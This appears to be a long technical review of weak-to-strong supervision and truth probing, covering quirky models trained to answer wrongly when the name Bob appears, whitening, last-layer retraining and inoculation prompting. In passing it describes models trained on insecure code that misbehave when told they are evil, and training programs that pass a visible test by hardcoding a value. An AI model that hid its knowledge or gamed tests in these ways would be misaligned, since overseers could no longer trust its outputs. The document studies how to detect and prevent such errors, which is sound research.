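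A politician's leaning is probably easier than the truth of a claim for an 8-billion-parameter model to identify. The wording often shows which side the politician is on, but checking the claim takes specific facts that the model may not have learned.

The last dataset contained comments from news sites. On the question of whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. So naming the intended concept in the prompt was often not enough to make a method classify comments by that concept.

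### How far the ensembles helped

An ensemble can help if truth is one of the prominent directions but not the most prominent. Some of the ensembles weighted each probe by its *AUROC* on the easy task, which is the probability that the probe scores a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that scored 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one that scored 0.5. Other ensembles needed no labels, and reversed any new probe that disagreed with the existing ensemble on most examples.

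*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same team, reports that the ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning in the political statements but did not solve the problem with the news comments. The combined methods did better than the others only some of the time.

Scaling the probes in an ensemble to give their scores equal variance made accuracy worse in the professor test. This scaling stops high-variance features from dominating, but with 128 or more probes, it also amplifies many directions that contain little except noise.

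The easy-to-hard probe's failure is the most surprising, because all of its labels were correct. Those labels may have covered too narrow a task. A statement of the form "x is larger than y" is true exactly when the first number is larger. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examines published probing results, reports how accurately probes trained on such statements classified statements of the form "x is smaller than y". A probe on a 13-billion-parameter model got only 7% right, so it had mostly learned to detect whether the first number was larger. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model got 55% right. Probes trained on both kinds of statement did far better on a different task, correctly classifying 97% of claims about Spanish translations.

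More varied labels may not be enough, though. Canavan and colleagues added more sets of simple statements to the easy task, but in preliminary tests the probe did about as well on the maths problems as before.

### Models that learned to give wrong answers

There is also good evidence that truth can remain accessible in a model that has learned to say something else. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a simple wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. For addition, Bob accepted a result if its first digit was one too high. For pairs of sentences, he answered "contradict" if the second sentence contained a negation and "imply" if it didn't,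 a habit that Gururangan and colleagues found in human-written datasets.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the correct labels from activations on Alice's prompts, and tested them on Bob's. If the models had represented only what the character in the prompt would say, these probes should have given Bob's wrong answers. In the middle layers, they usually gave the correct answers. In later layers they sometimes followed the model's output, and early layers contained little information.

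This makes the choice of layer important. Mallen and colleagues measured how far each layer's AUROC on Alice's prompts exceeded 0.5, then chose the earliest layer with at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scored 0.90, for example, they used the first one to reach 0.88.

They report a version of PGR based on AUROC, with 0 for a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and 1 for a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's. The best probe reached 0.89. In a harder test, the probes trained only on Alice's easy questions and had to judge Bob's hard ones:

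| Probe | Training data | PGR on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of activations | Alice's easy questions, with correct labels | 0.75 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| CCS | All questions | 0.15 |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| PCA | All questions | 0.36 |

A PGR of 0.75 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, on a scale that runs from 0.53 to 0.87. CCS and PCA don't use labels to find their direction, yet both did much better when someone had first selected the trustworthy examples. The truth and the model's output agree on Alice's questions, but the full dataset also contains Bob's rule, and without labels nothing steers a method away from it.

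*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, which is a recurrent network, and on a transformer of similar size. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions still reached an AUROC above 0.70 on Bob's hard ones, so the result doesn't depend on the transformer design.

Mallen and colleagues trained most of the quirky models with low-rank updates but fully fine-tuned some of them. The best probe's PGR was 0.76 with low-rank updates and 0.69 with full fine-tuning, so restricting the update may have made the truth slightly easier to recover. The restricted models still learned Bob's rules in most of the datasets, so any benefit is to someone reading the activations rather than relying on the model's answers.

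The set-up also gave truth an advantage. Half of each model's fine-tuning rewarded correct answers, which may have strengthened its representation of correctness. A student trained only on a fallible supervisor's labels would not have this advantage.

### How few labels it takes

When all the labels are correct, a probe needs very little capacity to find the truth. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions. They projected the activations onto the few directions most closely related to the correctness labels and trained a probe on the result. For every model, the probe did best with two to eight directions and got worse with more. For GPT-2, the smallest model, AUROC was 0.76 with three directions and 0.62 with 32.

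An even simpler classifier worked as well as the probe. It averages the activations for correct and incorrect answers separately, then assigns each new answer to the nearer average. With 25 labelled answers from GPT-2, it reached an AUROC of 0.69, which is 90% of its score with the full data. That percentage slightly overstates the result because guessing already scores 0.5. The 25 labels gave about 70% of the improvement over guessing that the full data gave. On Qwen2-7B, a larger model, the score rose from 0.78 with 25 labels to 0.91 with 400.

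Misconceptions are where these classifiers are most useful. Cho and colleagues compared the nearest-average classifier with Qwen2-7B's own judgement, meaning the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct:

| Dataset | The model's own judgement (AUROC) | Nearest average, with correct labels (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
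| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

On misconceptions, the model's stated judgement was no better than guessing, but its activations separated the right answers from the popular wrong ones very well. Across the same set of models, CCS scored between 0.54 and 0.85 on TruthfulQA, while probes trained with labels scored between 0.80 and 0.94.

It's less clear that these probes detect truth in general. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA could succeed by recognising what a popular myth sounds like. When Cho and colleagues tested such probes on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. On HaluEval, it was below 0.5 for every model, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.99. The probe directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval were almost at right angles. Training on several datasets at once raised the average on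 the first three to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models, but barely helped GPT-2.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the truth labels, such as whether a statement contains a negation. However, wording alone can rarely explain a probe's success. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, classifiers that see only a statement's words do little better than chance on most of the standard truth datasets.

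### What the labels decide

These results are compatible because truth is often linearly available without being the most prominent feature. Training on correct labels selects for truth over prominent features that don't predict those labels, so even a very small probe can find it. Without labels, the feature a probe finds depends on how accessible each one is, so it may find a feature tied to the professor or the politician's party instead.

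In the quirky models, whether a probe recovered the truth from the same activations depended on the labels used to train it. On Bob's hard questions, a last-layer probe trained on correct labels from Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as in Alice's prompts. A probe trained on those activations with Bob's labels averaged 0.53.

A fallible supervisor falls somewhere between these extremes. Take the earlier supervisor who replaces the truth, $y$, with an unrelated cue, $c$, on a random share $q$ of the items. Correctness shifts the activations by ±1 along one direction, and the cue shifts them by ±3 along another. The averages for the two labels then differ in proportion to $1-q$ along the truth direction and $3q$ along the cue direction. A new item's own activation multiplies these by 1 and 3 again, so the nearest-average classifier's score is proportional to

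$$(1-q)\,y + 9q\,c$$

An unpenalised linear probe with plenty of labels would learn $(1-q)y + qc$, as before.

| Labels that follow the cue | Wrong labels | Accuracy, nearest average | Accuracy, unpenalised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The nearest-average classifier, which is equivalent to a linear student with a very large weight penalty, needs the fewest labels but is the most easily misled by a systematic error. It switches from the truth to the cue once the supervisor uses the cue on more than 10% of items, when only 5% of the labels are wrong. The unpenalised probe does not switch as long as the supervisor uses the cue on less than 50% of items.

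Even correct labels can mislead the student if there are too few of them. In a small sample, a cue unrelated to the truth will still correlate slightly with the labels by chance, and here a correlation of about 0.11 in either direction is enough for the cue to outweigh the truth. That would happen about half the time with 25 labels and about one time in 40 with 400. Cho and colleagues largely avoided this problem by pairing a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, so that features of the question couldn't predict the label. The same precaution would help anyone who adds a few trusted labels to a larger flawed set.

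No experiment here tests the middle rows of that table. Farquhar and colleagues' methods had no labels, Cho and colleagues' labels were all correct, and Bob's labels followed his rule without exception. Canavan and colleagues tested neither fine-tuning nor any method that learns from a weaker supervisor. In their maths problems, the professor agreed with the correct solution only half the time, so following the professor had no advantage. A fallible supervisor who sometimes defers to the professor would make the professor's answer predict the labels. A direct test would vary both how often the supervisor defers and how tightly the student's capacity is limited.

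## Telling in advance whether a limit will help

Developers usually have plenty of inputs, the supervisor's labels for them and the student's activations, but few or no true labels. They can train students under several limits and compare them, but what they observe is often consistent with both a limit that helps and one that harms.

Suppose a supervisor scores each input by adding two unrelated Gaussian features of equal size, A and B. One is the intended concept and the other is the error. The student's activations have variance 9 along A's direction and 1 along B's. With a ridge penalty of $\tau = 1$, the student's output is 0.9A + 0.5B.

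| | A is the concept | B is the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Student's agreement with the supervisor | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Student's accuracy | 83.9% | 66.1% |

The labels, the activations and the student's scores are identical in the two columns, so a developer could not use them to tell the columns apart.

### Four signals that mislead

Low agreement with the supervisor, like misfit, could mean either that the student has avoided copying the supervisor's mistakes or that it has failed to fit the concept. In the table, the student disagrees with its supervisor on 8.9% of inputs in both cases.

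A close fit to the supervisor's labels is no easier to interpret. The student may have copied the mistakes, but it can also fit its training labels almost perfectly and still be more accurate than the supervisor on new inputs. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives an example in which the supervisor's only useful feature is 60% truth and 40% noise, measured by variance. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.4. The student has one direction that matches the truth exactly and a very large number of faint, random ones. It uses the random directions to reproduce the supervisor's labels on the training inputs, but they contribute almost nothing on new inputs, where the student's error is 0.16. Fit is therefore informative only when measured on held-out inputs, and even there it has the problem shown in the table.

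High confidence is misleading because the student learns its confidence from the same labels. With the graders who judge 40% of answers by length, a well-calibrated student that judges correctness with 75% accuracy will be 70% confident if it follows length and only 65% if it follows correctness.

Validation against the supervisor's labels would choose the same wrong student, although it chose correctly in the earlier example, where the student could read both features perfectly. To tell these situations apart, we would need true labels to measure how well the student reads the concept.

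### Predicting the student's error from activations

Xue and colleagues propose a metric that needs no labels. It compares what the supervisor and the student can each learn from their own activations.

We start with $n$ unlabelled inputs and one of the models. We discard the directions in which its activations vary little, then put the inner product of every pair of inputs' activations into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. From this we compute

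$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}K\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K + \beta I\right)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ stands for all the regularisation in training, including early stopping. Multiplying a list of $n$ labels by $P$ gives roughly what the model would learn from them. Like a ridge penalty, it shrinks low-variance patterns the most.

With $P_w$ for the supervisor and $P_s$ for the student, the metric is the size of

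$$P_s(I - P_w)$$

meaning the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch any list of labels. The term $I - P_w$ leaves the patterns that the supervisor can't learn, and $P_s$ keeps the part of those that the student could have learned. Xue and colleagues prove that if we apply this matrix to the true labels, the mean square of the result is approximately the gap between the student trained on the supervisor's labels and the same student trained on true ones. Since the true labels are unknown, the metric takes the worst case.

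They tested it in three settings, each with one student and many supervisors:

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | Three physical properties of molecules | A linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into vectors | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | A linear layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | The whole model |

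In total, the tests covered 52 language models and five language tasks, as well as the molecules. In every setting the student's error rose with the metric, with strong rank correlations. The metric also reflected differences that model size did not. Some small molecular models were better supervisors than larger ones, probably because they had trained for longer. Among the smaller language models, the metric still predicted the student's error on the reading task well, although size predicted it poorly.

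The result for Qwen-7B is the most surprising, since the theory covers only students with fixed features. The researchers used the pretrained model's activations from all its layers as a stand-in for those features, which worked better than using the last layer alone. A developer still has to choose $\beta$ and the cut-off for discarding directions, and can't check the choice without true labels.

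The metric predicts the student's *error*, not its gain over the supervisor. A better supervisor will usually produce a better student, so part of the correlation may reflect the supervisors' quality. The metric is useful for ranking supervisors, but it can't be used to choose a limit. Tightening the student's limit raises $\beta$ in $P_s$, which can only make the metric smaller, even when the limit is removing the concept. In that case, the gap shrinks because the student trained on true labels gets worse too.

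A more basic problem for supervisors with bad habits is that the theory assumes the supervisor trained on true labels and errs because its representations are inadequate. Suppose instead that the supervisor and the student have identical activations, containing both correctness and length, and that the supervisor learned from graders who judge 40% of answers by length. Without a penalty, $P_s$ and $P_w$ are the same projection, so the metric is zero, which predicts that the student will do as well as one trained on true labels. But the student learns $0.6y + 0.4c$, the same as its supervisor, and its mean squared difference from the ideal student is 0.32. The metric does not detect errors that both models can represent. It also cannot be computed if the supervisor is a person, because there are no activations from which to compute $P_w$.

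### Comparing the mistakes instead

We can also compare the two models' answers, which works for human supervisors too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

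Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is 0.69. If both were 90% accurate, the same agreement would give a $\kappa$ of only 0.44. Observed agreement can therefore be measured without true labels, but correcting it for chance requires them, because the correction depends on the models' accuracy. The full measure uses the models' probabilities and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

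The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks with the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. They measured how similar each student was to its supervisor before the student had seen any of the supervisor's labels. The more similar the two models were, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85.

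Much of that correlation comes from differences in accuracy. A student that starts far behind its supervisor disagrees with it often and also has a lot to learn from it. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35. This is statistically significant but explains only about 12% of the remaining variation.

The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training and 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels, while the supervisors averaged 79.2%. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and a student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it mostly did not copy these supervisors' mistakes. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong, so supervisors seem to pass on some knowledge that the student lacks,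 as well as bringing out what it already knows.

Among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when different developers had built them. If similar mistakes do limit what a student gains from its supervisor, future students may gain less. The evidence that they do is only correlational, as Goel and colleagues say, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

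Similarity measured before training shows whether the student already makes the supervisor's mistakes, but not how easily it would learn them. A student with no preference for long answers would look very different from graders who favour them, but might still learn to prefer them within a few hundred labels.

### Two worlds with the same data

Li and Cai prove that in general no cleverer signal can do better. Their example has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each independently +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is always $2u + z + v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$. The truth is either $0.5u + v$ or its negative.

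| | Truth is $0.5u + v$ | Truth is $-0.5u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's risk | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's risk | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Risk of a student trained on true labels | 1 | 1 |

A student that could also represent $v$ would copy the supervisor exactly, so the gain is also the effect of the limit. In the first world, $v$ is part of the truth, and the limit removes it. In the second, the supervisor has the sign of $v$ wrong, and the limit removes a mistake. The inputs, labels and trained students are the same in both. A procedure that uses only these cannot distinguish the two worlds, however many students it trains, so it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

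Using only competent supervisors does not remove this problem. In a second example from Li and Cai, every supervisor trained correctly on true labels. The truth is either $u + v + 2z$ or $u + v - 2z$. One supervisor can represent only $u$, so it outputs $u$ and has a risk of 5 in both cases. The student can use only the single direction $u - v + 2z$. Its risk is 4.83 in the first case and 7.5 in the second, so even a developer who knew the supervisor's exact risk could not tell whether the student would beat it. The metric of Xue and colleagues also has the same value in both cases, because it depends only on the representations. This doesn't contradict their results, since a worst-case bound can hold in both cases and still follow the trend across real models.

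These are worst cases for squared error and linear students. They show that a prediction made without true labels requires an assumption about the truth, but not that real tasks are evenly divided between the two worlds. One such assumption is that the student can represent the concept fully, in which case the misfit identity gives the gain of an unpenalised linear student. In the first example we could instead assume that the truth contains at most $\rho$ units of $v$, in either direction. The gain then lies between $1 - 2\rho$ and $1 + 2\rho$, so the limit must help if $\rho$ is below one half.

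### What a few true labels settle

Very little is actually missing. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the outputs of any two trained students, or of a student and its supervisor, and let $f$ be the truth. If we expand the squared errors, $f^2$ cancels:

$$\text{risk}(s_1) - \text{risk}(s_2) = \|s_1\|^2 - \|s_2\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(s_1 - s_2)]$$

We can compute the first two terms from unlabelled inputs. The last term is a single average, which we can estimate by multiplying each true label by the difference between the two outputs and averaging the products. In the first example, that difference is $v$, up to its sign, and one noise-free label is enough because the label times $v$ is always positive in one world and always negative in the other.

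The differences in real comparisons are smaller. The number of labels needed grows with the variance of the product and with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many labels. It doesn't depend directly on how many activations the student has. Comparing many students takes more labels only if the comparisons are unrelated. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for either 2 or 256 comparisons when all of them depended on the same unknown average. When each depended on a different average, 2 comparisons took 175 labels and 256 took 749. Students trained with neighbouring penalties probably differ in similar ways, which should keep the number of labels towards the lower end.

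For yes-or-no verdicts, only the items on which two students disagree affect which one is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 20% of items and the more restricted student is right on 60% of those, which makes it 4 percentage points more accurate overall. We'd need true labels for about 500 randomly chosen items for that difference to be two standard errors above zero, or about 100 if we chose only from items on which the students disagree.

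Rare mistakes are harder to catch. If the supervisor makes a particular mistake on 2% of inputs, 100 random labels have a 13% chance of containing no example of it.

A few hundred true labels can be far more useful for choosing between students trained on supervisors' labels than for training a student directly. Li and Cai compare the two uses for Gaussian inputs and a concept that the student can represent. With 100 true labels, a noise variance of 1, and a concept that occupies about 50 effective dimensions of the student's representation, any method that uses only those labels has an average squared error of at least 0.5. If the best mixture of two students, each trained on a different supervisor's labels, has an error of 0.1, then using the true labels only to choose the mixture gives an error of about 0.11.

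### A procedure to try

The theory and experiments suggest a way to check whether a limit will help before relying on it, but nobody has tested this method as a protocol.

1. Draw a few hundred inputs at random, obtain true labels for them and keep them out of training. Record the supervisor's label for each one as well.
2. Measure the codelength of the supervisor's labels on these inputs, using a probe on the student's activations. Do the same for the true labels, and for a copy of the true labels with enough random flips to match the supervisor's error rate.
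3. Train students on the supervisor's other labels, starting with the loosest limit and tightening it in steps.
4. At each step, measure accuracy separately on the trusted items that the supervisor got wrong and on those it got right.

The randomly flipped copy is necessary because mistakes lengthen the code even when they follow an easy cue. For the graders who judge 40% of answers by length, a linear probe with perfect access to both features still needs about 0.49 bits per label, because those features don't show when the graders were unsure. One thousand of their labels would take at least 485 bits, compared with 265 for correctness in the earlier example, although length is the easier feature. With random flips instead, the labels would take at least 722 bits. If the supervisor's labels take clearly fewer bits than the flipped ones, some of its mistakes are predictable. If they take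 fewer bits from the first few blocks, the mistakes are probably easy to learn, and a tight limit is risky. It would be a stronger warning if the supervisor's labels took fewer bits than even the *true* ones.

Codelength gives only a warning, and the fourth step is the actual test. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the supervisor's label is the truth plus a half-sized error, it would give these results:

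| Ridge penalty | Concept more prominent: supervisor wrong | Concept more prominent: supervisor right | Error more prominent: supervisor wrong | Error more prominent: supervisor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| $\tau = 1$ | 42% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| $\tau = 10$ | 79% | 100% | 0% | 72% |

We should tighten the limit in the first case and loosen it in the second. A supervisor that is 85% accurate would make about 75 mistakes on 500 trusted items, which is plenty to distinguish 42% from zero.

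Both measurements are necessary. On a yes-or-no task, a student that has learned nothing and guesses will be right on half of the items the supervisor got wrong, so a rise from 0% towards 50% may only mean that the limit has kept the student from learning. Accuracy on the other items would then also fall towards 50%. The steps should start from a loose limit, because the change can be abrupt. With the supervisor who substitutes a cue on 30% of items, the student is right on all of the items the supervisor got wrong until $\tau$ reaches 1.8, and on none of them after that.

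Once we have chosen a limit, we need fresh trusted items to estimate the student's accuracy, because the student that scores best of several on one small sample tends to look more accurate than it is. Li and Cai simulated 32 comparisons in which the true gain was zero, and ordinary confidence intervals became unreliable for the comparison that looked best. Using a separate confirmation sample fixed this.

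The trusted labels must also be free of the supervisor's habits. If the people who provide them share its misconception, the procedure will count the student's correct answers as mistakes, and collecting more labels won't reveal the problem. Asking only for labels that experts can give confidently reduces that risk, but those items are likely to be easy, and the graders in our example judge by length only when they are unsure. A limit could therefore appear to work on every item that anyone can check while the student still learns to prefer long answers on the rest.

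## What else can be changed when a limit fails

If a tighter limit makes the student copy more of its supervisor's mistakes, loosening it can also fail, because a student with enough capacity and labels eventually reproduces those mistakes. Developers can instead make the concept easier to learn, make the error harder to learn, or change the labels. The confidence loss and retraining on confident examples are poor substitutes for these changes, because both strengthen whichever feature the student already relies on more.

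### Language modelling on the task's own text

A language model trained on online reviews comes to represent sentiment prominently, even though nobody labels the reviews as positive or negative. Burns and colleagues applied the same idea to reward modelling. Each conversation in their data had at least two candidate replies. They first trained the student to predict the text of all the replies, ignoring which ones people had preferred. Then they trained it on the supervisor's labels as usual.

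This extra training raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had it too. Stopping at the best step, which can only be identified with true labels, brought PGR to 0.3–0.4. Some of the gain may come from leakage, because people or stronger models may have written some of the replies.

The method does not favour the concept over the supervisor's error. A student learning to predict replies also has to represent their length and style. This hardly matters when the supervisor is a small model with obscure confusions, but if supervisors prefer long answers, the extra training could make length more prominent too. Burns and colleagues did not test that case.

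### Fine-tuning on flawed labels, then probing with true ones

Training on the supervisor's labels can also make the concept easier to extract from the student. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a student on a weak model's labels, froze it, and then used true labels to train a linear probe on its final activations. The probe averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model and 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. It was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers, so the student's activations contained information about the right answers that its outputs didn't reflect.

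They compare this with a result about misleading cues from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The method first trains a network as usual on data in which a cue predicts the label. It then replaces the network's last layer with a new one fitted on a small held-out set that contains every combination of cue and label equally often.

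| Dataset and cue | Worst group, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (gender) | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (negation words) | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (mentions of social groups) | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

This works because the earlier layers had learned the concept anyway. In one test, every waterbird in the training images was over water and every landbird over land. The network got only 38.4% of the worst group right on ordinary test images, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

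The method fails if the network never learned the concept. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. If the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could still recover the harder object almost as well as possible. If the digit always predicted the label, recovery still worked when the object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. A supervisor's answer in the prompt also always predicts the label, so fine-tuning does not push the student to develop the concept, and the probe would have to rely on whatever the student had learned in pretraining.

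### Why the trusted set needs balance

Other researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even if the held-out set has the same imbalance as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested several explanations and found no improvement when the two sets had the same balance. The gains came from held-out sets that were better balanced, or from methods that balanced them indirectly by giving some examples more weight.

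Suppose length agrees with correctness on 80% of the answers in a trusted set, perhaps because the people who know most also write most. A restricted student that can identify correct answers with only 75% accuracy will then follow length, even though every label is true. If the collectors instead include equal numbers of long correct, long incorrect, short correct and short incorrect answers, length agrees with the labels only half the time, and the student follows correctness.

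Balancing the data may not be enough either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) that retraining the last layer can improve performance on the worst group, but the model remains susceptible to misleading cues.

### Giving every direction the same variance

Whitening makes a prominent error less accessible, even if no one knows what the error is. It subtracts the average activation, rotates the activations to make them uncorrelated, and divides each one by its standard deviation. A weight penalty then limits the use of every direction equally.

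Holstege and colleagues whitened the final activations of fine-tuned networks before fitting a linear probe. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher than without whitening, and 23.6 points higher than when they scaled each activation separately, which leaves the activations correlated. Accuracy also improved on CelebA, but the change on MultiNLI was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in that model. Whitening before last-layer retraining also helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

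These tests used the datasets' standard labels, not those of a weaker supervisor. To see what whitening does when a supervisor makes systematic errors, we can apply it to the earlier hypothetical students. With a ridge penalty of $\tau = 10$, their accuracy would change as follows:

| Student | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Cue replaces the truth on 30% of items and has nine times the concept's variance | 50% | 100% |
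| Continuous error, error more prominent | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Continuous error, concept more prominent | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| Length replaces the truth on 40% of items, student reads correctness with 75% accuracy | 50% | 50% |

Whitening helps in the first two rows, where the error has the larger variance. In the third row, it removes the advantage that made the limit work. In the last row, the student follows length because it can't read correctness well, and rescaling the activations doesn't change that.

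It can also amplify noise. A direction with a variance of 0.0001 ends up multiplied by 100, and if the variance is that small only because there were too few examples to estimate it, the probe can use the direction to memorise labels. In the model that Holstege and colleagues analyse, let $\psi$ be the number of noise dimensions divided by the number of examples. When $\psi$ is above 1, the squared weight that the probe puts on noise is proportional to

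$$\frac{\psi}{\psi - 1}$$

This is 2 when there are twice as many noise dimensions as examples, but 101 when there are only 1% more. In simulations, accuracy was poor when there were about as many noise dimensions as examples, and better when there were clearly more or clearly fewer. The usual fix is to adjust the estimated variances before dividing by them, so that the smallest ones are less extreme. Holstege and colleagues did this in their main tests, although it made no statistically significant difference on the real datasets.

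### Removing a known direction

If developers know what the cue is, they can try to remove it from the activations. They collect activations for inputs with and without the cue, take the difference between the two averages and scale it to length 1. Calling this direction $d$, they replace each activation vector $x$ with

$$x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

Fein and colleagues reduced length bias in reward models by removing a direction in this way. Removing the cue's direction can also weaken the concept if their directions overlap. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the removal takes away 36% of the variance along the concept's direction, which makes the concept less accessible. If all the student's layers are trained, it may also recompute the cue from the text.

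*Concept ablation fine-tuning* prevents some of this by keeping the unwanted directions out of the activations throughout training. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared it with other ways to learn a wanted trait from data that also shows an unwanted one. Averaged over nine tests, other methods were better at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one.

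### Naming the mistake in the training prompt

In *inoculation prompting*, developers train on the flawed data with an instruction to make the mistake in every prompt, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Since the instruction already accounts for the mistake, the student doesn't have to change its default behaviour to fit the data. If graders like long answers, for example, developers could state in the training prompt that long answers usually get higher marks.

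Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on restaurant reviews. They selected training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and the rest had 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews had the opposite correlation. Llama 3 8B lost much of its accuracy when trained without an instruction. The best instruction, which described the correlation, recovered most of the loss. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from having a different prompt in training.

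Selecting the reviews made the data unrepresentative but didn't change any ratings. In another experiment, closer to the case of a fallible supervisor, the training answers were programs that passed one visible test by returning a fixed value and failed on other inputs. With two of the four instructions tried, a model trained only on such programs wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training.

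Wichers and colleagues give an approximate formula for the effect. Let $T_0$ be the strength of a trait before training without the instruction, $T_s$ its strength before training with the instruction, and $T^*$ the strength that the training data rewards. After training, without the instruction, the strength is

$$T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over once the instruction is gone. In a small test with eight traits, $k$ was close to 1. Suppose a student starts with no preference for long answers and the labels reward a preference of 40 points. Ordinary training then produces a preference of 40. An instruction that already produces 30 leaves only 10 to learn, and one that produces 60 would leave the student with a preference for short answers.

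The formula suggests trying several instructions before training and choosing one that strongly elicits the mistake. In the restaurant test, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the mistake and how well it worked was 0.90, but in three other tests it was between 0.57 and 0.69. Small changes in wording can matter a lot. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better at reducing agreement with users' wrong solutions than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

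The formula applies to the concept as well, so an instruction that elicits both the concept and the mistake leaves less of each to learn. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on playful, brief replies with an instruction to be brief, and it learned to be playful but became hardly any briefer. When the replies were playful and empathetic and the instruction asked for playfulness, the model learned neither playfulness nor empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic.

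The mistake may also come back under some prompts. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but they misbehaved broadly when told that they were evil and, to some degree, when told that they write insecure code. A student inoculated against favouring long answers might favour them again when a prompt mentions length.

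### Training the mistake into an adapter

Inoculation prompting becomes unreliable if the student follows the instruction poorly, as models without instruction training often do, or if the student refuses or can't yet do what the instruction asks. It can still help a model without instruction training, as it did in the programming test. Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an *inoculation adapter*, a low-rank update trained only on examples of the mistake. They freeze the adapter and leave it attached while training a second update on the real data, then discard the adapter and keep the second update.

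In one test, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher that the model couldn't use on request. The aim was to teach the student French without the cipher. Students with an adapter never saw an unencoded French word in training, but they learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop students from learning the cipher. With adapters, fewer prompts could also bring an unwanted trait back, and their effect was weaker.

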